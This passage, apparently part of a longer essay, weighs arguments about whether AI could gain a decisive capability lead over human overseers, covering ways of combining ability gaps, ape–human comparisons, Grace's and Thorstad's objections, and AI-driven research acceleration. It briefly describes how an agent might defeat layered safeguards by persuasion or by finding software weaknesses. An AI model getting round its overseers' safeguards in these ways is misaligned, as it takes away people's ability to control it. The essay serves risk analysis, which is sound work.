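| Average | 2.5 | Strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another | Anyone who ranks agents by a single overall score |
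| Product | 27 | Each ability multiplies the value of the others | Defenders of premise 4 |
| Minimum | 1 | Success needs every ability, and the weakest sets the limit | Sceptics who expect bottlenecks |

Averaging abilities suits an agent that faces many unrelated tasks, but it is not very informative about an agent that needs several abilities for one plan. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence works similarly, except that it adds up results over environments instead of abilities.

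Multiplying the gaps makes premise 4 look strongest, but one weak ability can also shrink the product. If the agent were only a tenth as good as the overseer at getting around limits, the product would fall from 27 to 2.7, and if it couldn't get around them at all, the product would be zero. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors into one universal figure, because different dangers need different combinations. For example, someone can do great harm by misusing a system that has almost no autonomy, even though the product would be close to zero.

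The philosopher David Thorstad relies on something close to the minimum rule in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), where he points out that an algorithm can't run faster than its slowest component. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. This limit is less strict than the minimum rule. If a job has four equally long steps and the agent does three of them three times as fast, the job takes half the usual time, so its overall advantage is 2. Its advantage can't reach 4, however fast it gets at those three steps.

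None of the three rules fits an agent that can choose its method. A very persuasive agent doesn't need to pick the lock if it can talk someone into opening the door, so its largest single advantage may decide the outcome. An overseer can make the minimum rule more accurate by arranging safeguards that each take a different ability to defeat. This fails if the safeguards share a weakness, as Rost expects when the gap is large.

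All these calculations also assume that "three times as good at prediction" is a meaningful comparison. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a gap between AI capability and human control, but says there is no agreed scale for either. A widening gap doesn't by itself show that control is inadequate, since the safeguards may still be more than sufficient, and a constant gap may already be unsafe.

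### Apes, humans and culture

The usual reason for expecting a difference in kind is the comparison between humans and apes. In his essay *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) attributes humanity's dominance to "the unique ingenuity of our brains". A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and otherwise quite similar. If such a modest change made people so much more powerful than chimpanzees, a machine somewhat more intelligent than people might be far more powerful than we are.

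*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an essay that describes itself as underinformed musings, objects that human control over other animals is a sample of one. Chimpanzees are presumably smarter than the leopards they live alongside, but they don't control them, and leopards sometimes kill them. The essay finds no general pattern of the smartest animal in an area controlling the rest. It concludes that some particular divide separates humans from other animals, and that there may or may not be another between humans and AI.

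In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich offers a candidate for that divide. He argues that people copy one another so well that useful discoveries accumulate over generations, and that this matters more than any individual's problem-solving ability. A reader of the essay lists some of his evidence. Chimpanzees beat people on some tests of working memory and at choosing randomly in games that reward it. European explorers often died in places where local people lived well, because they hadn't learned the local skills. Some small, isolated societies lost technologies, such as boats, that their ancestors had made.

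The timing also supports Henrich's view. Our species is at least 200,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. No known improvement in the brain explains either. Language helps discoveries accumulate because a speaker can warn a child about a danger neither has seen, whereas an animal that learns by watching needs a demonstration.

*Limits to Learning* uses Henrich's account to argue that human brains grew larger because culture gave them more to learn, and that the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans is "small to none". The second claim goes too far, because no chimpanzee raised in a human home and trained for years has learned a full human language or passed on human technology. Culture explains how human power grew, but some individual ability to absorb culture must have come first.

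By the test above, chimpanzees and people differ in kind, because more chimpanzees and more lessons don't close the gap. It is less clear that AI could surpass people by a similar gap. One reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argues that a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, so machines could surpass people only in speed. This seems too simple, since chimpanzees do teach one another a little, and copies of a model can pool what they learn far more fully than people can. But people can learn from machines in ways that chimpanzees can't learn from people. Chess grandmasters, for instance, partly learned AlphaZero's concepts from a few examples. The ape comparison therefore makes it plausible that AI could gain a very large lead, but it doesn't show that teaching couldn't narrow that lead.

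### Humans with tools

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. His power comes from the knowledge, tools and institutions that other people built. A machine as clever as one person, without access to these, would be about as powerful as Alice.

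Grace applies this to the idea that a machine slightly smarter than a person could soon invent weapons better than ours. Such a machine would be competing with a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though they included the mathematician John von Neumann.

Grace doesn't think this makes people safe. She thinks AI systems remain at least as likely to outperform us, because they can read most of what humanity has written and can probably coordinate better than people do. Her account mainly changes where to look for the sources of their power, since much of a person's influence depends on being able to own property, earn wages and hold office, which people could refuse to let machines do. The objection also applies better to a single machine than to a million copies, which could divide up work much as a society does.

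Her second objection is that an AI agent should be compared with a person who has the latest AI to help, because people keep getting better tools. An agent that made pictures in 2022 would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in 2022 with an image generator. Kapoor and Narayanan later made a similar comparison.

Grace accepts that an agent would keep some advantages over a person with tools. Developers might be unable to build a tool version of some ability. An agent can also consider its final goal at every step, and it loses no time moving between its mind and its tools. She thinks the lost time matters mostly for small, quick tasks. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic may buy groceries more cheaply, but anyone making a large investment has time to use a calculator. If she is right, an overseer with tools should do better at the rare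 decisions about whether to give an agent new powers than at watching thousands of its small actions.

Her last example is companies, which cause trouble but which people mostly keep in check. They pursue goals and can do things no individual can, so the usual argument about AI would seem to imply that they will take control of the future. The comparison is reassuring about collective ability in general, but companies consist of people, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to the police. An overseer of a million copies of one agent can't count on any of them to do the same.

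### One ability or several

Critics of premise 2 object that intelligence isn't one quantity. Psychologists faced the same objection about human intelligence after Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. He explained this by a general factor, a single underlying quantity that raises or lowers all the scores together.

AI models show a similar pattern. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac examined 591 language models on 12 tests and found that the scores correlated strongly enough to suggest a general factor. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor, with diminishing returns. In 2025 Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI found that one general dimension explained much of the variation in leading models' benchmark results. He also found a second dimension that distinguished Anthropic's Claude models,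 which were good at long tasks with tools but weaker at vision and mathematics. Epoch's Capabilities Index, which Cunningham and colleagues use, combines results from many benchmarks into a single number.

This is good evidence that models which do better on one test tend to do better on others, but not that a model ahead of people on one test is ahead of them on all. Suppose three models score 20, 40 and 60 in coding and 10, 20 and 30 in household repairs. Their scores rise together perfectly, so a single general factor explains all the variation between them. A person who scores 30 in coding and 90 in repairs is behind two of the models at coding but far ahead of all three at repairs. The factor may also reflect money more than any single mental ability, since a developer that can afford more data and computing power can improve many skills at once.

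In direct comparisons with people in 2026, AI systems were clearly more persuasive in writing than elite debaters but only matched professional forecasters. So the critics are right that no single number describes the gap between people and AI. Those who expect AI to advance broadly also have some support, because newer models have tended to improve in many areas together.

### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

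Even if today's gap is one of degree, it might grow into a difference in kind without further human effort, as in Good's idea of a machine that designs better machines. Thorstad calls the modern version the singularity hypothesis, which holds that self-improving agents will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude ahead of the average person. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that machines may approach the human level, and disputes only the predicted growth.

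How long intelligence would take to grow a thousandfold depends on how it grows. At 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20. Models of an intelligence explosion usually assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad compares this with a well-known 1960 model that projected an infinite world population by 2026.

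He gives five reasons for doubt, including that a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence and that good ideas become harder to find. For example, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. He also argues that bottlenecks can slow the whole process even if most of it speeds up, and that growth eventually meets physical limits on energy, materials and the size of transistors.

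His remaining reason is that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in measured performance, for example in chess ratings. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the result depends on the scale used to measure performance. On the Elo scale, a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds of winning, and an overseer worried about losing a contest would care about those odds.

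Thorstad also responds to arguments for explosive growth. The philosopher David Chalmers points to Alan Turing, whose ability was perhaps only a little above average but who designed computers when others designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the start of the field, when easy discoveries were still available, and that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design. Bostrom treats the rate at which AI improves as the effort applied to improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so, and gives reasons to expect the difficulty to stay low. Thorstad accepts that some of these, such as training on larger collections of text, could bring quick early gains, but he does not think they give reason to expect lasting ones.

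His argument is persuasive against near-infinite growth within months. It is much weaker against premise 4, because people could lose control to an agent far less than a thousand times more intelligent than they are. Grace adds that feedback loops can be slow, and that technology has long been improving technology. She says chess programs reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997.

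### AI research done by AI

AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how chatbots that wrote short snippets of code gave way to agents that can write and edit entire files, and warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control. In an index published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

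Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. The two findings are compatible. Suppose the work that Claude led used to take 26% of researchers' time and now takes none. Research would then take 74% as long as before, which makes it about 35% faster. The gain would be smaller if Claude had taken over the easier work. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that helps someone pick apples, and starts from the common observation that agents have so far picked the low-hanging fruit.

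Cunningham and colleagues ask what it would take for the process to sustain itself, by which they mean that AI progress speeds up even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed. In their basic model, algorithmic efficiency is how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. It affects its own growth in two ways. Past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder, and better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help find better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if

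e₁ + e₂e₃ > 1

The elasticity e₁ measures the direct effect of past discoveries on the rate of new ones, e₂ the effect of more capable models on that rate, and e₃ the effect of better algorithms on capability. If e₁ is 0.6, e₂ is 0.5 and e₃ is 0.6, the total effect, e₁ + e₂e₃, is 0.9 and progress slows. If models become more useful in research and e₂ rises to 0.8, the total is 1.08 and progress speeds up. Complete automation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for progress to speed up.

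They roughly estimate that each extra point on Epoch's index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a figure of about 9% since coding agents appeared. So the loop doesn't seem to sustain itself yet, but the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out it reaching 15% soon. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain. For example, they found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run models for their own research.

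An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes only one of them cheaper. The total cost can then fall by at most half, however good AI becomes at that process. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. A shortage of human judgement, data or chips for experiments could also end an acceleration, although higher revenue might let a company buy more data and chips.

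They also separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones, probably in tasks where answers are easy to check, such as coding and much of mathematics. The gap between people and machines would then widen most where overseers are best able to check the work. But some of those tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software, can also be used to get around the limits that overseers set.
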